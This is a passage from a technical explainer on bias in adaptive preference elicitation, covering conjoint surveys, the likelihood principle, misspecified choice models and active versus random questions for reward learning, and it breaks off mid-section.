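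Hauser and Toubia's proof covers any error distribution that averages zero, as long as the larger partworth is less than twice the smaller one. Write w₁ for the larger partworth, w₂ for the smaller one, and f(e) for the probability density of the error e in the first answer. The average bias in w₁ is

∫ e f(e) de, taken over errors from −(w₁ − w₂) upwards

This bias is positive because the integral leaves out the most negative errors. The bias in w₂ is minus the same integral over the omitted errors. The errors average zero overall, so the two biases are equal. An equal bias is proportionally larger for the smaller partworth. In the example, it is 50% for the pocket and 33% for the handle.

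For cases with more features, Hauser and Toubia compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize. A program that searches many pairs for the smallest estimated gap tends to find one whose gap it has underestimated. The person's answer is then larger than expected, and the update tends to push the partworths up. The technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* contains no general proof for this case, so the evidence comes from simulations.

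### Simulated and real shoppers

Hauser and Toubia first simulated 1,000 people with identical tastes, who each answered 20 questions about a bag with ten features. The estimates for four of the features show the pattern:

| True partworth | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 18% |
| 20 | 23.6 | 18% |
| 50 | 55.4 | 11% |
| 100 | 111.6 | 12% |

If every partworth were too high by the same percentage, the bias wouldn't affect most business decisions, but unequal bias can. In this simulation, the feature with a partworth of 20 was a price cut of $30, so the feature with a partworth of 100 was worth $150 to people. The estimates put it at $142. A company that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

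To find the cause, Hauser and Toubia kept the questions that the program had picked but drew new random errors for the answers. The bias disappeared, so it came from analysing the questions together with the errors that had helped to select them, rather than from the questions themselves. In a related simulation, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so adding a few questions to a survey of ordinary length would do little to reduce the bias.

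They also had data from real people who each answered 16 questions about laptop bags. People were randomly assigned to a fixed set of questions (88 people) or adaptive ones (80 people). The partworths were 42% larger on average with adaptive questions. People appeared willing to pay $28 for a handle in the adaptive survey and $16 in the fixed one, so the two surveys would have led to different decisions about a $20 handle.

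Only part of that 42% is likely to come from the proven bias, which was 12–18% in Hauser and Toubia's simulations. Other possible causes are that the two groups contained different people and that, as earlier researchers had suggested, people stretch their answers to use the whole scale when every pair is close. Small partworths tended to be inflated more, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

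Balanced questions had other drawbacks in these data. The estimated response error was 16% larger for the adaptive questions, although some researchers had expected close comparisons to make people think harder and answer more accurately. Researchers also learn less about the size of the partworths from balanced ratings. If every pair were perfectly balanced, the true gaps would all be zero, and doubling every partworth would fit the answers equally well. In the simulations, the adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set.

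These results concern one selection rule and one kind of answer. Hauser and Toubia simulated people choosing from menus that a polyhedral method picked, and found no significant difference in bias between adaptive and fixed questions.

### The likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, answered with an argument based on the likelihood principle. This principle holds that all the information the data contain about a model's parameters is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the recorded data for each possible value of the parameters. Bayesian updating follows the principle because it uses the data only through the likelihood, which it multiplies by the prior.

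Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument from ratings to choices. Write u for the person's utilities, q₀ and a₀ for the first question and its answer, and q₁ and a₁ for the second. The probability of everything that happens after the first question is

P(a₀ | q₀, u) × Q(q₁ | q₀, a₀) × P(a₁ | q₁, u)

The middle factor Q is the probability that the selection rule picks the second question. It depends on the first answer but not directly on u, because the learner observes the answers but not the utilities. Q therefore multiplies the likelihood of every candidate u by the same number, which leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged. The same is true of the selection probability for every later question.

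Suppose two researchers each ask someone to choose between the two kettle answers. One plans to ask twice. The other plans to ask at most twice and to stop early if the person clicks on A. Both record a click on B and then a click on A. If p is the probability of choosing A, the likelihood is (1 − p) × p in both cases, so the researchers should draw the same conclusion about p.

Statisticians call a selection process ignorable when they would reach the same conclusions with or without a model of it. *On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) traces this idea to Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data. An adaptive survey fits his framework if the answers to unasked questions count as missing. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) sets out Rubin's two conditions. First, the data must be missing at random, which here means that the recorded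 answers account for which questions went unasked. Second, the researcher must assume no link between the parameters of the selection rule and the utilities. A program that picks questions using only the recorded answers meets both conditions, but an interviewer who also draws on personal knowledge of the respondent may not.

### Why both claims hold

Bias describes how a method performs over many repetitions of a study. As *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) explains, Bayesian inference uses only the data the study actually produced, so bias becomes relevant only when someone considers what other data the study might have produced.

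Suppose p is 50% and each kettle researcher reports the share of clicks that went to A. The researcher who always asks twice reports 50% on average. The researcher who stops at the first click on A reports 100% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5%. The second researcher's estimate is biased, even though a click on B followed by a click on A gives the same evidence about p whichever researcher records it.

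In the laptop bag example, Hauser and Toubia hold the true gap at 1 and average over the errors that people might make. A Bayesian who sees a first answer of 3 holds that answer fixed and averages over the true gaps that could have produced it. The gap could be 1 with an error of +2, or 5 with an error of −2. If these gaps were equally likely beforehand, the average is 3, so the answer needs no correction. If a gap of 5 was only a third as likely as a gap of 1, the average is 2. The average depends on the prior, not on the rule that picked the second question.

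The reply therefore doesn't remove the bias that Hauser and Toubia measured. Danaf and colleagues attribute that bias to leaving out of the estimates people's initial importance ratings, which the program had used to pick questions. This was true of the simulation with identical people. But in another simulation, Hauser and Toubia included the ratings, and the estimates were still too high by an average of 4.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The bias fell to 0.1 points when they removed utility balance from the selection rule. The program weighted the ratings and the later answers equally, which was reasonable because their errors were equally large.

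A full analysis can give consistent estimates, which approach the truth as the sample grows. Danaf and colleagues treat consistency as a more useful standard than unbiasedness for choice models, because the usual estimates are rarely unbiased in small samples even without adaptive questions. Suppose a thousand people all have partworths of 3 and 2. Estimating each person's partworths separately and then averaging them gives results that stay near 4 and 3, however many people take part. Fitting one pair of partworths to everyone's answers together gives results close to 3 and 2, because the errors in the first answers cancel.

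### Differences between people

Fitting everyone's data together works in that example only because everyone has the same tastes. The reply holds only if the likelihood is correct, including its account of how people differ.

Suppose instead that people make no errors, but each person's partworths for the handle and the pocket can be anywhere from 2 to 8, with an average of 5. The second question is always about the feature that the person values less, so the answers to it average 4. Fitting the data as if everyone had the same tastes then gives 4 for both partworths. Estimating each person's partworths separately gives exactly the right values, which average 5.

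Hauser and Toubia found this effect in a simulation with ten features and varied tastes. The true partworths averaged 55, but a single fit to everyone's answers gave an average of 32. In the real laptop bag data, the single fit gave partworths 53% lower with adaptive questions than with fixed ones, whereas separate estimates were 42% higher. The same survey can therefore seem to exaggerate or understate people's preferences, depending on how the researcher combines the answers.

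A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids the choice between the two approaches by estimating each person's utilities and the amount of variation between people at the same time. The accuracy of its estimates still depends on its assumptions about that variation and about how people answer. If the choice model is wrong, adaptive selection can cause what Sloman and colleagues call active learning bias, which collecting more answers does not remove.

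### Discarded answers

The reply also needs every answer that influenced the selection of later questions. If a researcher discards the first answer, the probability of the second question becomes

Σ P(a₀ | q₀, u) × Q(q₁ | q₀, a₀)

where the sum runs over all the answers the person might have given. This expression contains u, so it no longer cancels. The fact that the learner asked a particular question is now evidence about the person's utilities, and an analysis that ignores it has the wrong likelihood.

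Danaf and colleagues measured the damage with 10,000 simulated people who chose between monthly transport plans. Each person saw 16 menus of three plans and could also decline all three. The first two menus were random. Each later menu contained the three plans, out of ten, that the person seemed most likely to want given their earlier choices. The researchers then estimated how much people valued access to public transport, using a hierarchical model. The true average was 1.00:

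| Latest menu in the analysis | Estimate from all menus so far | Estimate without the first two menus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By the third menu, people whose earlier choices showed they liked public transport were seeing more plans that included it. When those earlier choices were left out of the data, the model assumed that these people had typical preferences and had been shown those plans by chance, and its estimate of the average value of public transport nearly doubled.

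The error shrank as the analysis included more menus, because more of the selection then depended on answers that were still in the data, but it didn't disappear for every parameter. After all 16 menus, with the first two left out of the analysis, the estimate of people's general willingness to buy any plan was −0.42, compared with a true value of −0.50. Danaf and colleagues also warn that they haven't proved that the error always shrinks this way.

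Researchers can discard such answers without noticing. In a transport survey, they might show car options only to people who said in a preliminary questionnaire that they would consider buying a car, then leave the questionnaire out of the analysis. Or they might alternate between urban and suburban trips, with each answer affecting the next question, then fit a separate model to each kind of trip. Danaf and colleagues warn that both practices can give inconsistent estimates. In their 2007 study of 2,255 wine consumers, Toubia and colleagues used the initial importance ratings both to pick the questions and to estimate the partworths, and cited the reply to Hauser and Toubia as their reason.

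## What changes when a wrong choice model also picks the questions?

With a fixed dataset, errors in the choice model affect only how the researcher interprets people's choices. In active elicitation, they also affect which pairs people compare and how often, which changes the utilities that fit best. The resulting estimates can be worse than those from a fixed dataset, but they can also be better, because some active learners mostly ask about pairs that the model gets right.

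### One model, two uses

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) points out that an active learner uses its model both to select data and to draw conclusions from them. A wrong model can make both fail together. In the earlier example with questions about length and tone, a learner that assumes a rationality parameter β of 3 when it is really 1 asks about length, although the question about tone would be more informative. It then draws too strong a conclusion from the answer, assigning 95% probability to the person's apparent taste in length after one click, when 73% would be right.

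*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes expected information gain as particularly fragile, since a question can look informative only because the model is wrong.

According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), the common assumption that noise is constant also makes a learner favour pairs of very different options. People may find such options hard to compare because they have too little in common, and so answer unreliably. In that case, the learner asks the questions for which its assumption about noise is least accurate.

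A wrong model can mislead a learner even if the person never makes a mistake. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives examples with people who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount but treats a 10% chance as if it were 19%. They prefer a 10% chance of $100 to a certain $15. A learner that assumes expected utility infers that they value $15 less than 10% as much as $100, which rules out the true figure of 15%. If the learner works by eliminating possible utilities, it will design every later question to choose among wrong ones.

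Two groups of researchers have tried to separate the effect of picking questions from the effect of interpreting answers. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulated a robot that could ask a person for a demonstration, a comparison or the moment at which to stop. The robot used either the true β for each kind of feedback or a default of 1, and this was set separately for picking questions and for interpreting answers. Using the true values to pick questions was particularly important when the person was much more reliable in comparisons (β = 10) than in demonstrations (β = 0.1). When the default was too high for every kind of feedback, using the true values to interpret the answers had a large effect.

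In other tests, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a learner that treats every answer as reliable becomes confident in the person's mistakes. Sloman and colleagues found something similar in linear regression, where assuming more noise than there was eliminated active learning bias. When they kept the questions picked under the lower noise level and raised only the noise level used for fitting, the bias fell by almost as much, so nearly all of the benefit came from more cautious conclusions rather than better questions.

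### Near-ties under two kinds of noise

Whether a selection rule helps or harms depends on where the choice model is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a simple model of careless answers, in which a person follows the usual choice rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. If the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 × Bradley–Terry probability

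This has the same effect as reversing 5% of choices by mistake, which shrinks large gaps more than small ones. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates a true gap of 4 as 2.65 and a true gap of 0.5 as 0.45.

Someone might answer carefully but flip a coin when two options differ in utility by less than 1, because they can't tell them apart. Their answers to questions about these near-ties reveal nothing, but they choose correctly when the gap is 4.

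A learner that asks only about near-ties can still estimate a large gap by adding up small ones. Suppose there are intermediate answers between the best and the worst, each 0.5 better than the last:

| | One answer in ten is a coin flip | Every answer is a coin flip if the gap is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap of 0.5, asked directly | 0.45 | 0 |
| True gap of 4, asked directly | 2.65 | 4 |
| True gap of 4, added up from eight gaps of 0.5 | 3.59 | 0 |

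A rule that favours questions between nearly equal options gives the better estimate of the large gap when people are careless, but a useless one when they can't perceive small differences. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of noise is present can't tell in advance whether to favour such questions.

The answer also depends on what the utilities are for. When two options' utilities differ by 4, the careless person picks the better one about 93% of the time. The estimate of 2.65 predicts this correctly, while the estimate of 3.59 predicts 97%. Asking about near-ties therefore gives a more accurate utility but a less accurate prediction of the person's clicks. The estimate of 3.59 might be preferable for training an assistant on people's utilities, but 2.65 is better for forecasting clicks.

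### How the errors combine

Tang, Sloman and Kaski divide a learner's prediction error into three parts. For each question, "true" is the real choice probability, "best" is the prediction of the best-fitting utility for the target distribution, and "learned" is the learner's prediction. They measure fit by squared error, so the best-fitting utility is the one with the lowest average squared error. The learner's average squared error is then the average, over the target distribution, of

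(best − true)² + (learned − best)² + 2 × (best − true) × (learned − best)

The first part is the misspecification error, which no choice of questions can change. The second is the estimation error, and the third is a cross term that can be positive or negative.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the best-fitting utility predicts 65%. The table shows the parts for this one question, in squared percentage points, for two possible predictions by the learner:

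| | Learner predicts 70% | Learner predicts 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification error | 25 | 25 |
| Estimation error | 25 | 9 |
| Cross term | +50 | −30 |
| Total | 100 | 4 |

If the learner predicts 70%, its error is in the same direction as the model's and adds to it. If it predicts 62%, its error cancels most of the model's.

Such luck can't hold over the whole target distribution, because by definition no other utility in the assumed class has a lower average error there. A negative cross term can therefore at most cancel the estimation error. More answers reduce the part of the estimation error that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from an unrepresentative mix of questions. That second part and the cross term together make up the active learning bias.

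In linear regression the cross term is zero, because the errors of the best-fitting line are uncorrelated with any change to its slope or intercept. The Bradley–Terry curve is nonlinear, so its cross term generally isn't zero.

### Questions that are rare in the data

A small error in the model can become a large error in later use if the data contain few of the questions that matter. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a bound. Let ε be the largest error that the best function in the class makes on any question. Let C be the largest ratio between a question's frequency in the target distribution and its frequency in the data. With unlimited data,

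squared error on the target distribution ≤ C × ε²

This happens because the fit minimises the average error in the data, regardless of where the errors fall. Suppose one set of utilities is wrong by 5 percentage points on every question. Another is exactly right except on questions about kettles, which make up a sixteenth of the data, where it is wrong by 20 points. Both have an average squared error of 25, since 20²/16 = 25, so the fit will select the second set if its average error is even slightly lower. If users then ask only about kettles, the squared error is 400, 16 times as large. Amortila and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the error can come arbitrarily close to the bound. With limited data, their bound has another term that is also proportional to C but shrinks as answers accumulate.

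The theorem concerns least-squares regression, but the same argument works for a Bradley–Terry fit if divergence replaces squared error. In the earlier example with circular preferences, equal utilities had a divergence of 0.020 on every pair. In the dataset with shares of 45/45/10, A–C comparisons had a share of 0.10, whereas a target that weights the pairs equally gives them 0.33. The ratio C is therefore 0.33/0.10, or 3.3, which gives a bound of 0.067. The actual divergence was 0.032, about half the bound.

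Tang, Sloman and Kaski add a cross term to the bound and average it over the questions in the data instead of the target distribution. A positive value of this average lowers the bound. If the best-fitting utility predicts 65%, the learner predicts 70% and the truth is 60%, asking about the same pair again will tend to lower the learner's prediction, towards both the best fit and the truth. This benefit is limited to small samples, because with unlimited answers, a fit that minimises the error on the questions asked can't have a positive cross term on those questions.

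In two of the three simulated tasks, the selection rule with the lowest error had the least representative questions, so a mix of questions close to the target is not always best. Both bounds also assume that the questions are drawn independently from one distribution. An active learner's questions are not drawn this way, so the bounds don't strictly apply to active elicitation.

### Unrepresentative questions without feedback

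An active learner can ask an unrepresentative set of questions without reacting to any answers. For example, in linear regression with a known amount of noise, the best questions don't depend on the answers.

Suppose someone rates answers on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings follow a parabola that rises from 0 for an empty answer to 10 at 500 words and falls back to 0 at 1,000 words. A learner that assumes a straight line asks only about the shortest and longest answers, because those two lengths determine a line most precisely. It gets a rating of 0 for both and predicts 0 for every length. If it had asked about random lengths, it would have fitted a flat line at 6.7, the average rating. Over all lengths, the root-mean-square error is 7.3 points with the questions the learner picked and 3.0 with random ones.

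Sloman and colleagues found this kind of bias when they fitted straight lines to data from quadratic curves. When the model was flexible enough to include the true curve, active and random questions eventually led to the same accuracy, but active questions got there faster. With straight lines, active questions led to worse predictions than random ones. The bias was larger when the line was a poorer approximation, even though the learner's choice of questions could not depend on how wrong its model was. They saw the same pattern when they restricted the questions in other ways, so a static dataset with a similarly restricted mix of questions would have the same problem.

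### When answers affect later questions

In nonlinear models such as Bradley–Terry, the most informative question depends on the current estimate, so an error in interpreting one answer can change the next question. This feedback can increase the original error.

Suppose a person's utility rises by 1 for each unit of length, but one answer in ten is a coin flip. A learner whose choice model omits the coin flips estimates the weight on length by asking about pairs with a predicted utility gap of about 2.4, which are the most informative. Even if it starts with the correct weight of 1, the coin flips make a true gap of 2.4 look like 1.95, so its estimate falls to 0.81. It then picks pairs with a true gap of about 3, because their predicted gap is now 2.4. Coin flips distort larger gaps more, so the estimate falls again. Over many questions it settles at about 0.74, where a true gap of 3.26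 looks like 2.4. If the learner had kept asking about the original pair, its estimate would have stayed at 0.81.

Feedback can also correct an error. Suppose instead that the person flips a coin only when the gap is below 1, and the learner starts with a weight of 5, which is much too high. The learner asks about a true gap of 0.48, and the answers are coin flips. Its estimate falls, so it asks about options that are further apart. Once the true gaps are above 1, the answers follow the model and the estimate approaches the correct weight.

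Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study this loop in general form. Someone repeatedly takes an action, observes a result and updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule, using a model that may be wrong. For an active learner, the action is a question and the result is an answer. After many rounds, the learner's beliefs concentrate on the utilities that come close to minimising

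Σ (share of past questions) × (divergence between true and predicted answers)

This is the same weighted sum as for a static dataset, but the shares now depend on what the learner believed earlier. If the shares settle, they must settle at a point where the best-fitting utilities lead the learner to keep asking questions in the same proportions. Economists call such a point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) defines it as an action and a belief such that the action is optimal given the belief, and the belief best explains the data the action produces.

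The shares can have several resting points, and Esponda and colleagues give examples in which they never settle. Their theorem covers many rules for choosing actions, but it is less informative when the learner chooses questions by expected information gain. If the learner is certain of the utilities, every question has an expected gain of zero, so the theorem alone doesn't determine which questions it will ask.

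The circular preferences from earlier show how several resting points can arise. People pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. Suppose a learner always asks about the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. If the first answers favour A over B and B over C, the predicted gap is largest between A and C, so the learner stops asking about that pair. The answers about the other two pairs keep supporting the order A, B, C. The learner comes to predict that people pick A over C 69% of the time, when they do so only 40% of the time. Different early answers would have led to the order B, C, A or C, A, B, and later answers would have supported that order just as well.

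Expected information gain avoids this problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing A and C gives information about both smaller gaps at once, so the learner keeps asking about that pair. With many answers, it asks about the three pairs about equally often and ends up close to equal utilities, which is also the best fit for a target that weights the pairs equally. The choice model is just as wrong under both selection rules, but expected information gain spreads the questions widely enough to limit the resulting error, while the other rule selects questions that don't reveal the misfit.

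*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that feedback can make results depend on chance even in enormous studies. In its simulated trials, an algorithm assigned one of two treatments to each person, at random in the first round. It then fitted a straight line to estimate how the treatment's effect varied with a characteristic of the person, and in the second round it favoured the treatment that seemed better for each person. The true effect followed a U-shaped curve whose best straight-line approximation was zero everywhere, so random errors in the first round determined which treatment the algorithm favoured for each person in the second.

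The researchers then fitted a straight line to both rounds. One of its coefficients was clearly positive in some trials and clearly negative in others, and the spread across trials barely changed when the number of people rose from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The average over many trials was correct, but a researcher normally has only one.

Zhang and colleagues explain that this happens only if the model used in the final analysis is wrong. It also requires a selection rule that switches abruptly when an estimate crosses a threshold. A rule that changes its probabilities gradually gives similar data in every large trial. Their algorithm was designed to improve health rather than to choose informative questions, but a learner that always asks the highest-scoring question can switch just as abruptly.

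### Is a static dataset any closer to the target?

In a static dataset, answers don't affect which questions are asked next, but the mix of questions can be further from the target than an active learner's. Suppose half of an assistant's users ask about computer code and half about household jobs. If 90% of the requests in a static dataset are about code and 10% are about household jobs, the ratio C is 0.5/0.1, or 5. If an active learner asks about household jobs 30% of the time, its ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. With unlimited data and the same model, the bound on the active learner's error is a third as high.

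If a dataset contains no questions of a certain kind, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. An active learner may do better, because its uncertainty about such questions gives it a reason to ask them. But it can only ask them if they are among its candidate questions, which they aren't if it picks from the same dataset.

Decisions made before anyone fits a model can also favour some pairs over others. For example, HH-RLHF excludes the weakest preferences. If annotators answer carelessly at a constant rate, this removes the comparisons that distort utilities least. If they choose at random whenever two replies seem equally good, it removes mostly uninformative answers. Filtering a fixed dataset can therefore introduce the same error as a poor selection rule in active learning, and avoiding that error may depend just as much on luck.

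The fairest standard for both is a random sample of questions from the target distribution. It has a ratio of 1 and no active learning bias, although the misspecification error remains. An ordinary preference dataset is rarely such a sample, so comparing active elicitation with random questions doesn't show whether it would do better than the datasets developers use.

### When active selection is likely to help

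The number of questions matters because active selection can reduce chance errors even while it adds a lasting bias. In the earlier example about how long an answer can get before a person prefers a summary, 100 random questions gave a standard error of 16 words, and 100 questions near the limit gave 5. Suppose a wrong model also adds a lasting error of 10 words to the active estimate but none to the random one:

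| | Typical error with active questions | Typical error with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 11 words | 16 words |
| 1,000 questions | 10 words | 5 words |

The active estimate is better up to about 230 questions and worse after that. So someone who can ask each person only twenty questions may reasonably accept a bias that would be unacceptable in a dataset with a million comparisons.

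The size of the misfit matters too. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, consider questions such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. People may care more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young, and a linear model leaves out such interactions. In simulations, active questions kept an advantage over random ones when judgments involved only a few of these interactions, but the advantage shrank as the misfit grew.

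Keswani and colleagues also found that the benefit of active selection depends on the source of the noise. Choosing questions by expected information gain still helped when a random error affected the final comparison of two utilities, but mostly stopped helping when the weights varied from one question to the next. A likely reason is that in the first case the learner can get clearer answers by asking about options that are further apart. When the weights vary, moving the options further apart increases the noise in the same proportion as the utility gap, so the answers become no clearer.

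Active selection also relies on old answers still reflecting the person's preferences. If the person changes their mind partway through, the learner keeps choosing questions suited to their earlier preferences until it has enough new answers. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, but a fit that treats old and new answers alike will still mix the two sets of preferences.

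## What have comparisons of active and random questions found?

Active questions usually do better than random ones when the fitted model matches the way people choose. The advantage shrinks as the match gets worse, and in some experiments random questions do better. Most of this evidence comes from simulated people and tests predictions of new choices, so it is less clear whether active questions bring the fitted utilities closer to the true ones. In studies with real people, active questions didn't help with crowd-sourced judgments of simulated robots, but adaptive surveys predicted shoppers' choices better than standard surveys did.

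### Choosing between gambles

In the linear regressions described earlier, the answers had no effect on which questions came next. Sloman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they did. A simulated person could accept a gamble, or decline it and get nothing. Each of the 200 gambles had a probability p of winning an amount G, and otherwise led to a loss of L. The learner assumed expected utility theory and valued each gamble at

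V = p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

The logistic function of V gave the predicted probability that the person would accept. The learner had to estimate only α, a number between 0 and 1. When α is below 1, winning $100 is worth less than ten times as much as winning $10.

In each of 1,000 simulations, the learner asked 100 questions, either chosen by expected information gain (active questions) or drawn at random from the 200 gambles. Sloman and colleagues then measured the log loss of its predictions for all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, both kinds of question led to predictions almost as good as those of the true model, but the learner needed fewer active questions to reach that level.

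The simulated people in the next test followed cumulative prospect theory, which values a gamble at

V = w(p) × G^α − w(1 − p) × λ × L^α

The number λ, between 1 and 2, makes losses count for more than equal gains. The function w distorts probabilities, so a 10% chance might count as 22%.

No value of α can reproduce such a person's choices. Under expected utility theory, an even chance of winning or losing $10 has a V of zero whatever α is, so the learner predicts that the person will accept it half the time. Someone with α = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 who doesn't distort probabilities will accept it only 31% of the time. An active learner would never ask about this gamble, because under its model the answer reveals nothing about α.

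With people of this kind, active questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. Sloman and colleagues measured the bias as the percentage by which the learner's loss exceeds that of the best-fitting utility. For example, losses of 0.60 and 0.50 give a bias of 20%. The bias was generally larger when expected utility theory described the person less well, although this relationship was less consistent than in the linear regressions.

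As in the linear regressions, the bias was smaller when the learner assumed more noise than there was. The learner multiplied V by 0.1 before applying the logistic function, while the simulated people chose as before. A value of 2 then implies a 55% chance of accepting instead of 88%. This also slows learning. To tell a value of +2 from a value of −2, the learner needs ten matching answers to become as confident as it would have been after one.

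Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial task that is closer to a Bradley–Terry fit with a missing feature. The true probability of a "yes" was the logistic function of a quadratic curve, but the learner fitted the logistic function of a straight line. Active questions led to higher error than random ones at all three noise levels the learner assumed. Assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it. The researchers deliberately picked curves that a straight line fits badly, so these results don't show what typically happens.

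### Simulated moral judgments

After 100 questions about a single number, chance errors are small, so a lasting bias is easy to see. Keswani and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the learner estimated 3 to 15 weights from 5 to 50 answers. They simulated moral choices between options whose features had values from 1 to 10. In most tests, the simulated person's utility was a weighted sum of those values.

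The learner fitted a linear support vector machine, which looks for the weights that separate chosen options from rejected ones by the widest margin. This method predicts which option someone will pick, but not the probability of that choice. For each question, the learner used a random pair, the pair closest to a tie, or the pair with the highest expected information gain. For the two active rules, it searched 1,000 random pairs at each step. The main score was accuracy, the share of 1,000 new comparisons that it predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people.

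The table compares expected information gain with random questions:

| What the simulated person did | Accuracy with active questions |
|---|---|
| Followed a weighted sum of the features, without noise | Better |
| Also used a few interactions between features | Better after 30 questions |
| Used many interactions, or many features missing from the model | About the same |
| Followed a few if–then rules, with many features | Slightly better after 30 questions |
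| Followed a few if–then rules, with few features | About the same or worse |
| Made random errors when comparing the two utilities | Better, even with large errors |
| Used slightly different weights for each question | About the same, unless the variation was small |
| Dropped all but the most important of 5 features after 10 questions | Better again within about 10 questions |
| Dropped all but the most important of 10 features after 20 or 30 questions | About the same or worse |

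In the kidney example, an if–then rule might give priority to any patient over 50 and otherwise ignore exact age. A weighted sum can only approximate this rule because it gives every extra year the same weight.

Asking about the pair closest to a tie was less robust. It beat random questions when the errors in comparing utilities were small, but not when they were large. It also took longer to recover after a change in preferences.

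Active questions did most clearly worse than random ones when people changed their preferences late. When the model was badly wrong, the two mostly tied. Sloman and colleagues, by contrast, found that a wrong model made active questions worse than random ones.

One likely reason for the difference is the number of answers per weight. With ten or more weights and at most 50 answers, active questions can reduce chance errors enough to make up for some bias.

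The two groups also scored predictions differently. Suppose a person picks A over B 60% of the time. A learner that predicts 60% and one that predicts 90% have the same accuracy, because both name A as the likely choice, but their average log losses are 0.67 and 0.98. If active questions make a learner too confident without changing which option it expects people to pick, log loss, the measure Sloman and colleagues used, gets worse while accuracy stays the same.

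### Judging robots: simulated and human answers

Active selection for neural reward models has had mixed results from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this rule led to worse performance than random questions.

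*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares active and random questions using both simulated and human answers. Its 12 tasks came from a public collection of recorded robot behaviour, in which simulated robots had to walk or run, twirl a pen or find their way through a maze. Each question compared two clips of 50 time steps. A simulated judge preferred the clip with the higher total reward, but Bradley–Terry noise made roughly 5–15% of its answers wrong.

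The learner fitted a small neural network and also assumed the Bradley–Terry model, so its choice model was correct. It started with 8 answers and then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Zhou and Biyik scored it by the log-likelihood it assigned to 3,000 other answers, averaged over the course of questioning.

To calculate expected information gain, a learner needs many plausible versions of the network whose predictions it can compare. Zhou and Biyik tried five ways of producing them:

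| Source of the plausible networks | Gain in score from active questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks trained separately (an ensemble) | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| A bell curve around the weights of one trained network (Laplace approximation) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random samples of the weights in the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| The new subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

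The subspace method tracks the learner's uncertainty along 200 directions in the space of network weights, instead of for every weight separately.

Active questions clearly helped three of the five methods. The subspace method's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and dropout showed no gain. The learning method mattered more than the choice of questions in this experiment. Even with random questions, the subspace method scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with active ones.

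The results also depended on the selection rule. Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with uncertainty sampling and with a rule that picks the pair on which the plausible networks disagree most. Neither rule beat random questions for the two most accurate methods, the subspace method and last-layer sampling. With the disagreement rule, the subspace method did very badly on two of the 12 tasks.

Better predictions also didn't clearly improve robots' performance. Zhou and Biyik trained robots with the reward models from each of the five active learners, and the robots performed about equally well. They did as well as robots trained on the benchmark's own rewards, or slightly worse.

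The researchers then replaced the simulated judge with crowd-sourced human answers for the same 12 tasks. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active questions than with random ones.

Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd contained people with different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. This would fit Keswani and colleagues' results, in which active questions mostly stopped helping when the weights varied from one question to the next. The weights also vary in this way if a different person answers each question.

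However, Zhou and Biyik didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by fitting each annotator's answers separately. The annotators may also have made more mistakes than the simulated judge, or judged the clips by something other than progress on the task. The experiment therefore shows that the gains from simulated answers didn't carry over to these human answers, but not which difference was responsible.

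### Adaptive surveys with real shoppers

Market researchers have found larger benefits with real people, but from surveys that change more than the choice of questions. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, compared a standard conjoint survey with a popular adaptive one. In the standard survey, people choose from a series of menus that a statistical design fixes in advance. The adaptive survey has four stages:

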